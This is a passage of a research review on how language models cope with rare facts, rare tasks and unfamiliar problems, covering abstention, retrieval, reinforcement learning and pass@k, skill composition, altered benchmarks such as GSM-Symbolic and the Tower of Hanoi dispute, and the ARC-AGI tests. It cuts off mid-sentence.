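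Models trained on the larger corpus did better even on words that occurred equally often in both corpora, perhaps because they understood the surrounding text better. Accuracy on words seen once also stayed above chance. The researchers suggest that a model may infer a word's meaning from familiar fragments or learn it from a single exposure. When they trained models on whole words instead of fragments, accuracy on once-seen words fell to chance with the larger corpus but not with the smaller. They suspect that the model trained on the larger corpus had learned these words and then forgotten them.

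### Improbable tasks and answers

A question can also be rare because of its wording or the task it sets. Godbole and Jia (2023), in *Benchmarking Long-tail Generalization with Likelihood Splits*, measured this kind of rarity with a language model's probabilities and put the least probable examples of a dataset in the test set. The best models at the time had an error rate a third higher than on a random split for yes/no questions, and nearly twice as high for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

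McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, predicted that models trained to predict text would do worse on improbable text, even in tasks where probability should be irrelevant. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven simple tasks, including decoding shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is common online, where people use it to hide spoilers, and a shift of 2 is about 60 times rarer. The same procedure decodes both, but the two models did much better with a shift of 13. GPT-4 gave "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" as its decoding of a sentence, written with a shift of 12, about something not having been planned from the beginning.

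To vary the probability of the answer, the researchers took 100 sentences from a news site, replaced some words with unlikely ones, and then shuffled the word order. GPT-4's accuracy changed as follows.

| Task | What varied | More probable or common | Less probable or common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift of 13 | Answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | Answer | 97% | 53% |
| Encoding with a shift of 13 | Input | 21% | 11% |
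| Translating into Pig Latin | Variant of the task | 42% | 23% |

Bayes' rule gives a possible explanation. The most probable output for a given input is the one that maximizes

P(input | output) × P(output).

Only one sentence fits a given cipher text, so the estimated fit of every other sentence should be zero, and how common each sentence is should not matter. But a model's estimates are rarely exactly zero. If the model estimates that the correct sentence fits ten times better than a wrong one, but the wrong one is a hundred times more common as text, the wrong one comes out ten times more probable.

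McCoy and colleagues used plain prompts and did not claim that models are incapable of these tasks, only that the improbable versions are harder. In October 2024 they repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* The model did much better on rare variants than earlier models had, and on the original tests it handled them about as well as common ones. A gap reappeared when the researchers made the tasks harder, for example by having it sort words that all began with "i" into reverse alphabetical order. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It scored almost 100% on both common and rare kinds of acronym, but wrote far more hidden reasoning for the rare kind, and this extra reasoning made up for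 part of the disadvantage. McCoy and colleagues suggested avoiding the problem by running program code, which shifts letters equally well whatever they spell.

### What current models recall, and when they abstain

Models now know many more obscure facts than models did in 2022. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tests recall on 1,094 long-tail questions, each with several documented answers. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi-K3 gave at least one verified answer on 97–98% of them. Kimi-K3 has more than a trillion parameters, a tiny fraction of the size Kandpal and colleagues projected models would need. Kandpal and colleagues used different questions, so this result doesn't directly refute their projection, but it is a reason not to rely on it. All three models gave the complete set of answers only about half the time, so a user who asks about a disputed date may get only one of the documented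 versions.

Some of the remaining errors concern facts that the model has stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that distinguishes facts a model lacks from facts it has stored but fails to recall. The leading models had stored nearly all the facts tested but often failed to recall them. When the models could reason before answering, they recalled a substantial share of the facts they had otherwise missed. A wrong answer is therefore weaker evidence than it once was that a fact was too rare to learn.

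Models have improved less at abstaining. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) uses more than 100 questions that team members wrote about their own niche fields, such as how many goals one footballer scored in the Premier League. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 32% of them wrongly, Gemini 3 Pro answered 10% wrongly in a single run, and neither model ever abstained. Gemini 3 Pro's higher accuracy makes it more useful, but users still get no warning of which answers are wrong.

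Stating a penalty for errors in the prompt does not reliably fix this. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) applies the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues to 200 questions from SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions. OLMo 2, a small open model, abstained on 11% of the questions when the prompt set a 75% confidence threshold and on 12% when it set a 90% threshold. OLMo 3, also a small open model, abstained on 88% at the lower threshold, but all 24 of its answers were wrong. The paper also quotes a score for Gemini 3 Pro of −1.50 points per question on the full original test at the 90% threshold. A model that answered everything and got a quarter wrong would score the same, and a model that never answered would score zero.

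Reasoning does not always help models abstain when they should. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), a version of Llama trained on the outputs of a reasoning model was slightly more accurate than the ordinary Llama 3.3, at 81% against 78%. But it abstained on only 46% of the questions where it should have, while the ordinary version abstained on 66%. OpenAI's o1 was 80% accurate and also abstained on 66%, so reasoning doesn't inevitably reduce abstention. Models can also abstain when an answer exists. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), three leading models replied "Unknown" to 15–22% of the solvable problems in one set of logic puzzles. A high abstention rate alone therefore doesn't prove that a model recognizes what it doesn't know.

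### Looking the fact up

In retrieval, a search tool supplies text to the model, so the model no longer has to recall the fact. But somebody must have written the fact down, the search must find that text, and the model must read it correctly.

Kandpal and colleagues first gave models the Wikipedia passage that contained the answer, to test how well they could use it without having to search. Accuracy rose sharply, especially on rare facts. They then had a simple search program choose three paragraphs for the models to read. This also helped most on rare facts, although the program was somewhat worse at finding those facts.

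Retrieval can also reduce accuracy when the search returns the wrong text. Mallen and colleagues gave GPT-3 one retrieved passage per question. The passage corrected GPT-3's answer on 17% of PopQA questions and turned a right answer into a wrong one on 10%. It contained the answer in 88% of the corrected cases, but in only 14% of the cases it made worse. On another 49% of questions, GPT-3 was wrong with and without the passage, which contained the answer just 11% of the time. Most of the remaining errors therefore came from the search. Retrieval did harm mainly on questions about popular subjects, which GPT-3 already knew, so the researchers tried retrieving passages only for less popular ones. This raised the best accuracy by 5.3 points, to 46.5%. Algayres and colleagues saw a similar pattern with rare words. Adding a training sentence that contained the word raised accuracy on the rarest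 words by about 5 points on average, but lowered it on more common ones.

Search has improved a great deal since then. When they could use tools, the models tested in *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) answered almost every question correctly. But each question in that test has a single undisputed answer, so the test favours search.

Search cannot help with subjects that nobody has written about. *LLMpedia* (2026) had GPT-5-mini write about a million encyclopedia articles, moving outwards step by step from a starting subject, and checked a sample of the claims. Between one step out and six, the share of claims confirmed fell from 94% to 56%, while the share that could not be verified rose from 4% to 43%. The share shown to be false stayed below 2%. The paper attributes this to missing sources rather than hallucination. That may understate hallucination, since an invented detail about an obscure village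 would also count as unverifiable. Of 433 subjects without a Wikipedia page, 28% had no usable evidence anywhere on the web, so a reader could not check those articles by searching either.

When a language has little written text, there are fewer pages to find, and models read them less well. Badhe and colleagues report severe drops in performance in Amharic and Sepedi, partly because tokenizers designed for English cut words in these languages into many short pieces. They also cite work in which models stopped following instructions properly in such languages. Performance also fell when people typed Indian languages in Latin letters, even where the models seemed to have understood the message. Searching in English and translating the result helps only if the fact has reached an English page, which is least likely for local history, customary law and other matters that people mostly discuss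 in their own language.

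## Training experiments that plant rare tasks or withhold combinations

In a training experiment, researchers control what a model sees, which they can only estimate when they study a corpus that somebody else collected. They can invent a task absent from ordinary text, plant it in the training data at a chosen rate, and train several models that differ only in that rate. They can also teach a model two skills separately and withhold every example that requires both. If the model then solves a combined problem, it can't have memorized the solution. The drawback is that the tasks are artificial and the models are usually small.

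### Why small models fail to learn rare tasks

Larger models recall more rare facts, but perhaps they only learn faster, and a small model would catch up with more data. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, argue that on some tasks it never would. They begin with a standard formula for the loss of a model with N parameters after training on D tokens:

L = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

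L₀ is the loss that no model can avoid, and researchers fit the other constants to past training runs. More data shrinks only the last term, so a small model's loss can't fall below L₀ + A/N^α. A large enough model can get below that level with a finite amount of data. If the formula holds, the larger model has then learned something that no amount of data would teach the smaller one.

Huang and colleagues trained simple networks on a mixture of 32 regression tasks, in which a network predicts numbers from other numbers. Each input was a list of 1,024 random numbers, and each task depended on its own part of the list, so learning one task didn't help with another. The network had to compress the list into N numbers, which all 32 tasks shared. N now stands for the network's width.

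A feature here is a piece of information about the input that a task needs. Its strength is the amount by which the task's error falls once the network keeps that information. Huang and colleagues multiply the two quantities that matter:

utility = frequency of the task × strength of the feature

They prove that the network with the lowest average loss keeps the N features with the highest utility. Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the examples and a rare task 5%, and each task's features have strengths 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The features then rank as follows.

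| Rank | Feature | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common task, first feature | 0.950 |
| 2 | Common task, second feature | 0.238 |
| 3 | Common task, third feature | 0.106 |
| 4 | Common task, fourth feature | 0.059 |
| 5 | Rare task, first feature | 0.050 |
| 6 | Common task, fifth feature | 0.038 |

A network of width 4 uses all four places for the common task and learns nothing about the rare one, although it could learn the rare task if trained on it alone. A network of width 5 learns the rare task's main feature. The result also depends on the tasks themselves. The rare task's main feature would rank third instead of fifth if the common task had only two features, or if the rare task made up 12% of the examples.

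The trained networks behaved as the rule predicts, and training them ten times longer did not reduce the loss further. Wide networks learned a task that made up 0.25% of the examples. When the researchers also varied how many features the tasks needed, the networks sometimes learned a feature of a rarer task before the weaker features of a more common one.

Huang and colleagues also studied how training reaches the outcome that the ranking describes. A task produces large updates while much of its error remains and small ones once the network has learned it. A narrow network never fully learns the common tasks, so their updates keep changing the weights that a rare example has just adjusted. In the simplest case, a network with one place and two tasks, each common example multiplies what the network retains of the rare task by about 1 − 2η, where η is the step size. With η = 0.01, about 82%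 remains after ten common examples and 13% after a hundred, so a network that meets the rare task once every hundred steps almost starts again each time. A wide network soon learns the common tasks, so their updates shrink and what it has learned about the rare task survives until the next rare example.

A rare task usually has few examples and long gaps between them. To separate these two disadvantages, the researchers withheld the rare task for a fixed number of steps and then put all the missed examples into one batch, which kept its total frequency the same. With a gap of 1,280 steps, narrow networks learned some of the task from each batch but lost it before the next, while wide networks kept enough to build on. Longer gaps did harm at every width, but much more in narrow networks. Some of this harm could come from having fewer updates, because one large batch produces only one. But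 the researchers also measured the decay between batches directly, which is good evidence of forgetting.

### Planted tasks in real language models, and grokking

Huang and colleagues then trained versions of the open language model OLMo, with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They gave 100 randomly chosen tokens hidden values from 0 to 99 and planted two tasks that use these values. In the comparison task, a third token shows whether the first value is smaller than the second. In the example "address analyze pony", "pony" is one of the two possible answers. In the modular addition task, the third token has a value equal to the sum of the first two, minus 100 if the sum reaches 100, so 60 and 70 give 30. Each task has 10,000 possible pairs. The researchers made half available for training and kept the other half for testing.

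The researchers planted the tasks at rates from about 1,000 examples per batch to one example every ten batches. The larger models could learn tasks that appeared much less often than the smaller models needed, and they also answered pairs that the researchers had kept out of training. Widening the gaps between examples while keeping the total number fixed again made learning worse. The researchers also compared the direction of the updates from ordinary text with the direction that would improve the comparison task. The two often overlapped by chance in the 20-million-parameter model, so ordinary text kept disturbing what the model had learned, but they hardly overlapped in the billion-parameter model.

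Modular addition is also the classic example of grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and learns the rule behind them only after much more training. Alethea Power and colleagues named the phenomenon in 2022. A network that has only memorized its training pairs does no better than chance on other pairs, which is about 1% accuracy when there are 100 possible answers. With further training, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rises. Networks that reach this stage represent the numbers as positions on circles, so adding works like turning a clock hand, and 100 falls in the same place as 0.

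Only the larger OLMo models grokked modular addition, and only when the examples were frequent enough. Huang and colleagues conclude that memorization can be a step towards learning a rule, because a model has to retain individual examples long enough for the pattern in them to accumulate. Their conclusion goes further than Feldman's argument, in which a memorized example helps only with later cases of the same kind.

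These results may not carry over fully to real rare tasks. The planted tasks had nothing in common with the surrounding text, whereas an obscure legal rule shares its vocabulary and much of its reasoning with common ones. Training on the common rules could therefore help a model learn the obscure one as well as make the model forget it. The researchers did not test models above 4 billion parameters, and they regard their explanation as one of several reasons why size helps. The explanation also suggests that a developer can add more training examples of a task that a small model keeps missing instead of using a larger model, an alternative that The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills* emphasizes. But the developer would have to know in advance which rare tasks users will bring.

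### Step-by-step reasoning outside the training data

A model that writes out its reasoning might cope better with unfamiliar cases, because it can break them into familiar steps. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) tested this with models trained from scratch in DataAlchemy, an artificial environment that lets researchers control all the data a model is given. The study varied the task, length and format of the problems. If a model has learned to add three numbers in written steps, for example, asking it to multiply them would change the task, giving it six numbers would change the length, and laying out the problem differently would change the format.

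The study found that the reasoning broke down on problems beyond the training data, and called it "a brittle mirage". It attributes this to models writing reasoning that resembles their training data, which produces correct answers only when the new problem is similar enough to the old ones.

Results from such small models may not apply to large ones. In the OLMo experiments, larger models learned rules that smaller ones missed in the same data. Large commercial models have also trained on far more tasks, lengths and formats, so a change that falls outside a small model's training data may fall well within a large one's. But size doesn't remove the problem, since o1-preview still did worse on rare variants of the harder tasks that McCoy and colleagues gave it. The controlled study is good evidence that written reasoning alone doesn't make a model independent of its training data, but it can't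 show where any particular large model's limits lie.

### Pass-at-k and what reinforcement learning adds

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes its existing ones more reliable. If it only improves reliability, pre-training largely determines which unfamiliar problems the model can solve at all.

Much of this dispute depends on a measure called pass-at-k, usually written pass@k. It is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

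pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem on 1% of its attempts has a pass@1 of 1% but a pass@256 of about 92%. To estimate pass@k, researchers collect n attempts, count the number c that are correct, and calculate the chance that k attempts drawn from the n include a correct one:

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. If 2 of 10 attempts are correct, for example, the pass@5 estimate is about 78%.

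Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256 at the same time. Suppose a model solves each of two problems on 5% of its attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first on 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, but its average pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in open models tested on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The models did better on a single attempt after reinforcement learning, but their base versions did better when allowed tens or hundreds of attempts per problem. The researchers also tested Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, over the course of its training, and it had these scores on held-out mathematics problems.

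| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics contest, the base model solved 23 at least once. A version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a group of programming problems, a model trained with reinforcement learning solved one problem that its base model did not, and failed to solve four that the base model did.

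A correct final answer can be a lucky guess, and lucky guesses become more likely as k grows. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems. In one set of school mathematics problems, the base model solved 25 of the hardest only rarely, but for 24 of these it produced at least one sound solution. They also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, but they checked only two problems.

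The training method may explain this. A model is rewarded only for correct solutions that it produces itself. If it solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, there is less than a 1% chance that a set of eight attempts will include a success. In common versions of the method, the model learns from differences between rewards, so eight failures produce no useful signal. Rare successes in reinforcement learning therefore have much the same disadvantage as rare tasks in pre-training. Yue and colleagues contrast this with distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one. The distilled model they tested did better than its base at every k, because its training included solutions that it might never have found by itself.

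Experiments that control pre-training also suggest that the results of reinforcement learning depend heavily on the base model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) trained models with 5 million to a billion parameters on human chess games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. For a given amount of reinforcement learning, the loss at the end of pre-training predicted performance well. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cites an earlier experiment by Zhao, Meterez and colleagues, who varied the mix of pre-training data and found that reinforcement learning mostly amplified patterns the mix had already produced.

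Neither experiment settles what should count as an ability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would solve any problem given an astronomical number of attempts, but they reply that their base models needed only hundreds, a practical number for a developer. But a user who asks once gains a lot when pass@1 rises from 10% to 28%. The base model's wider coverage helps only if something, such as a proof checker or a set of program tests, can pick out the correct attempt.

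### Stricter scoring and longer training

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that pass@k is the wrong measure because it gives credit for correct answers reached by faulty reasoning. It proposes a stricter version that requires the reasoning and the answer to be correct, and reports that reinforcement learning then helps at every k. This conflicts with what Yue and colleagues found when they read solutions, though they read only a small number. The objection is weaker for programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck, and Yue and colleagues found the same pattern there as in mathematics.

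When reinforcement learning begins may also matter. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), researchers applied it directly to a model partway through pre-training, and both pass@1 and pass@32 rose on a set of school mathematics problems. When they first fine-tuned the model on worked examples, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. Even without that fine-tuning, pass@k could still fall at larger k, since some base models in the study by Yue and colleagues overtook their reinforcement-trained versions only after hundreds of attempts.

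Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change their result. Liu and colleagues reported in 2025 that prolonged reinforcement learning enlarges the set of problems a model can solve. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) has since compared 20 released models, including ProRL v2 from that line of work, with the models they started from. All the starting models could already write out long reasoning, a case that Yue and colleagues had not settled.

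Yang divides the change in pass@1 into three parts. Finishing is the gain from answering within the token limit. Reliability is the gain from answering correctly more often on problems that the starting model could already finish. Reach is the gain on problems that the starting model finished and got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the corresponding losses.

With limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change came from finishing within the limit. Much of that gain disappeared when the starting models could use more tokens. On the problems where reinforcement learning had helped most at the 4,000-token limit, the starting models' accuracy rose from 44% to 80% when the limit was raised to 64,000. The trained models had scored 68% at the 4,000-token limit. Where the starting models already had enough tokens, most of the gain was in reliability. Reach added at most 2.1 percentage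 points on each of the four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and only 3.5% of these successes held up.

ProRL v2's entire gain on physics at its training limit came from finishing its answers in time. This is evidence against longer training greatly expanding what a model can solve in physics, but it doesn't rule out a large expansion on other kinds of problem. The study is a single-author preprint covering models of up to 32 billion parameters. Outsiders can't easily repeat it on the leading commercial models, because they would need access to each model as it was before reinforcement learning.

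### Learning to combine skills

A model could also gain a new ability by learning to combine skills it already has. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested this with invented functions that transform strings of letters. For example, if f reverses a string and g repeats its last letter, applying f and then g turns "abc" into "cbaa". The researchers first taught a model the separate functions, then rewarded it for correct answers to problems that combined two of them.

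The model learned to solve combinations it had not met in training, including combinations of more than two functions. The skill also carried over to a different kind of task if the model already knew that task's separate operations. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these results. Reinforcement learning on single functions did not teach the model to combine them either, so the training problems had to require combination. In a blog post about the work, Yuan and colleagues argue that earlier pass@k results showed no new skills because the base models already did well on the test problems with enough attempts, which left little room for improvement.

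*Select and Improve* (2026) found a different result with chains of algebra problems. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts worked if the model had first seen worked examples of two-part chains. Without those examples, it brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each part separately. The results may differ because a model has to complete some chains by chance before it can earn any reward, and it is less likely to do so with three to five parts than with a pair of functions. This is a guess, since the two studies used different tasks.

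In other experiments, too, models had to learn the separate skills first. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a small Llama model that learned the separate skills and then received reinforcement learning on combinations solved 37% of problems in the hardest test. A version fine-tuned directly on worked combinations solved 10%. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports a similar benefit from training larger models on pairs of existing problems, joined so that the answer to the first became part of the second. Compared with reinforcement learning on the original problems, this raised accuracy on chains of three problems from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion.

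Success also depends on how the skills fit together. In *OMEGA* (2025), models learned pairs of mathematical skills separately, often reaching more than 69% accuracy on each, but in almost all cases failed on problems that required both. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) ran a similar test with programs that simulate moving objects. After training, models wrote fully correct programs for 60–70% of problems with unseen combinations, such as a rotating box together with a moving one, compared with almost none before. The paper suggests that a programmer can often combine two simulations by joining their code, whereas a mathematical problem may require a new idea to connect two methods. Joining code resembles the condition in the composition theorem of Zhou and colleagues, where the learner succeeds because the effects of the parts add up.

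Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied how the form of a combination affects learning, using the game Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had seen in training and with new arrangements of operations. They learned balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c − d) before deeply nested ones, and still had trouble with expressions nested on the right, such as a − (b × (c + d)).

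Models do much worse when a problem requires an operation they have never learned. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, success stayed near zero on objects that moved in qualitatively new ways, and *OMEGA* found the same in most tests that required a new strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) trained models to build binary search trees, which organize items along one dimension, and then tested them on k-d trees, which organize points in several dimensions. Building a k-d tree requires dividing a set of points along a chosen dimension, a step that binary search trees never use. The training transferred only weakly to this task. It also helped only a little on familiar tree problems restated in everyday language.

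## Tests on altered problems and unfamiliar tasks

Outside researchers can't choose what a commercial model trains on, so they use two kinds of test to find out whether it has learned a rule or only stored examples. In the first, they take a problem that models usually solve, change it in a way that should make it no harder, and check whether accuracy drops. In the second, they invent tasks unlike anything public, so that the model has to work out the rules during the test.

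### How contamination inflates scores

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies, in the training data. It often happens by accident, because people copy benchmark questions into papers, forums and code repositories, and developers later collect those pages. Suppose 30% of a test's questions appeared in a model's training data with their answers. If the model recalls all of those answers and can work out half of the remaining questions, it scores 30% + 0.5 × 70% = 65%, although it would get only 50% on new questions of the same kind.

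Altering a problem guards against memorization because the memorized answer no longer fits. The alteration has to leave the difficulty unchanged, or a lower score could reflect a harder problem. An invented task gives stronger protection, but only while it stays secret and nothing public closely resembles it. Designers usually try such tasks on people first to check that the tasks are solvable.

### The same riddle with different numbers

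Alice has three brothers and six sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have? The answer is seven, because Alice is his sister too. If she has four brothers and two sisters, the answer is three, and with four brothers and one sister it is two. The answer is always one more than the number of Alice's sisters, however many brothers she has.

In 2024, models that did well on standard benchmarks failed this riddle. *Alice in Wonderland* (2024), the first report of the test, describes a breakdown in all the leading models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The journal version, Nezhurina and colleagues' *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models* (2026), focuses more on how accuracy changed between versions of the riddle. Most models did much better on some versions than on others, although the structure and difficulty were the same. Many scored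 close to zero overall, and conventional models often gave confident, plausible explanations for their wrong answers.

These swings are more informative than the low averages. A model that fails every version may have misunderstood the question, but if a model solves one version and fails another, its method must depend on details that should make no difference. Nezhurina and colleagues gave the models control problems of similar form to rule out simpler causes, such as trouble reading numbers. They suggest that leaked test questions may explain the same models' high scores on standard benchmarks.

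The reasoning models o1-mini (September 2024) and DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) did clearly better than conventional models, but their accuracy still varied strongly between versions of the riddle. Given their age, these results are weak evidence about models released in 2026. A perfect score from a newer model would also be hard to interpret, because the riddle has been public since June 2024 and may be in the training data.

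### Changed rules and irrelevant details

Wu and colleagues had tried a more drastic alteration in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), keeping a familiar procedure but changing one of its assumptions. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in ordinary arithmetic but 100 in base nine, where each column carries at nine instead of ten. Other tasks used a programming language that counts list positions from one instead of zero, or a chessboard on which knights and bishops had swapped starting places.

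GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 usually did better than chance on the changed tasks but much worse than on the familiar ones. Simple check questions showed that the models had often understood the new rule. They also tended to do better at arithmetic in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are rarely used.

But a person fluent in base ten would also make more mistakes in base nine, at least at first, so these changes made the tasks somewhat harder. All four models date from 2023, before developers trained models to reason at length. The closest later evidence is the retest by McCoy and colleagues, in which o1-preview handled rare ciphers about as well as common ones until the tasks became harder.

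In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple returned to milder changes. They turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times to make 50 sets of 100 questions. They tested more than 20 models, from small open ones to GPT-4o and o1-preview. Accuracy varied between sets and was usually lower than on the original questions, but the drop was often small, and for GPT-4o it was less than a percentage point.

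Chance explains part of the variation. A model with a true accuracy of 90% will typically score within about three points of that on a set of 100 questions. Some of the new numbers also made the arithmetic harder. A drop that appears in most models is less likely to be due to chance, but in the strongest models, chance and harder arithmetic left little of the drop unexplained.

A second test in the same study added a detail that sounded relevant but didn't change the answer, and this had a larger effect. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, but some models subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy on such problems fell by as much as 65%, and o1-preview scored about 77%, compared with about 95% on the original test. School problems rarely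 include a number the solver doesn't need, so a model trained on many of them may have learned to use every number it finds.

Live Science, citing OpenAI's own figures, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a test of expert-level mathematics. That score makes trouble with school arithmetic unlikely, but FrontierMath doesn't test for it directly. Nezhurina and colleagues found that models could score high on hard benchmarks and still fail on simple variations, so the only way to know whether current models still make such mistakes is to run the variations on them.

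### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Another Apple team, Shojaee and colleagues, varied the size of a problem instead of its wording. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 7 disks need 127 moves, 10 need 1,023 and 15 need 32,767.

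Conventional models matched or beat reasoning models on the easiest puzzles. Reasoning models did better at medium sizes, and beyond a certain size both kinds failed completely. Near that size, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not help much. Many readers took these results as proof that the models could not really reason.

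Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed the model Claude Opus as a co-author. The paper contained mistakes, and Lawsen later said he had meant it partly as a joke, but two of its objections were serious.

The first concerned output limits. The models had to write out every move, and the list for a large tower would not fit. If a move takes about ten tokens, a limit of 64,000 tokens can hold the moves for 12 disks but not for 13. Lawsen also asked models for a short program to print the moves for 15 disks, and they wrote one correctly.

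His other objection was to the river-crossing puzzles, in which pairs of people cross in a small boat and nobody may be left with someone else's partner unless their own is present. These puzzles have no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but the Apple researchers had included such cases and marked the models as failing them.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then repeated parts of the study in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). On river crossings that could be solved, models succeeded with more than 100 pairs. These crossings are easier than they sound, because they need a boat that holds at least four people, which lets one couple ferry the others over, pair by pair. Models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, though that takes only 255 moves, which fits easily within the limit.

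So output limits don't explain all the failures, but accuracy can collapse suddenly without a sudden loss of ability. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, it solves the puzzle with 7 disks on 88% of attempts, with 10 disks on 36% and with 12 disks on less than 2%. The results support a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests, which is that reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a long procedure step by step, even one they could write as a program.

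Neither the limits nor the impossible puzzles easily explain one further result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve a five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed to get three pairs across a river, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that river crossings with more than two pairs are scarce on the web. This is doubtful, since three couples with a two-person boat is a classic version of the puzzle.

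### The ARC-AGI grids

Unlike altered problems, the ARC-AGI tests were meant to have no familiar starting point. In ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet published in 2019, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. In a simple task, the rule might be to fill closed loops with yellow. The only prior knowledge needed is of basic ideas such as objects, symmetry, and inside and outside. Every task has its own rule, so a solver can't reuse the answer to one task on another.

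Progress was slow for five years. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best private score rose from 33% to 55.5% during 2024. One successful method was test-time training, which continues to train a model on a task's own examples before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and o3 then also made progress by reasoning at length.

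*ARC-AGI-2* (2025) kept the format but made blind search less useful. Its tasks often require several rules in sequence, and people take about 300 seconds on an average task, compared with 30 on ARC-AGI-1. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%. In December 2025, ARC Prize listed Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6% and, at 54%, a system that repeatedly refined Gemini 3 Pro's answers. A year later, according to the winners' press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. Yi-Chia Chen's winning system scored 91.25% using open-source models and no internet access.

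The rise does not show how novel the tasks still were to the models. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer can prepare a model for a secret test without seeing any of its questions. The developer has a model invent and solve tasks in the same format, checks the solutions with a program, and trains on the reasoning that worked. After millions of such tasks, a secret task is likely to resemble one in the training data. The foundation believes something like this happened with both grid tests, by accident or on purpose.

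Its evidence includes a remark in the reasoning of Gemini 3 Deep Think. Models receive the grids as arrays of digits, and the foundation's prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours. Gemini 3 nevertheless called 3 green and 6 magenta, which matches the ARC-AGI colour code. The model had therefore learned the format in training. This does not prove that it had seen the secret tasks, or show how much of its score was due to knowing the format.

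### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grid puzzles with games whose rules and goal the player has to discover. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The first level is easy enough to show how the game works, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned. To limit wins by luck, designers reject a level if random play wins it more than once in 10,000 tries.

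Of the 135 games, 25 are public examples. The foundation uses another 55, the semi-private set, to test commercial models and reserves the remaining 55 for competitions. The private games are harder than the public ones and have different mechanics by design, so training on the public games should help less with them.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For one level it is

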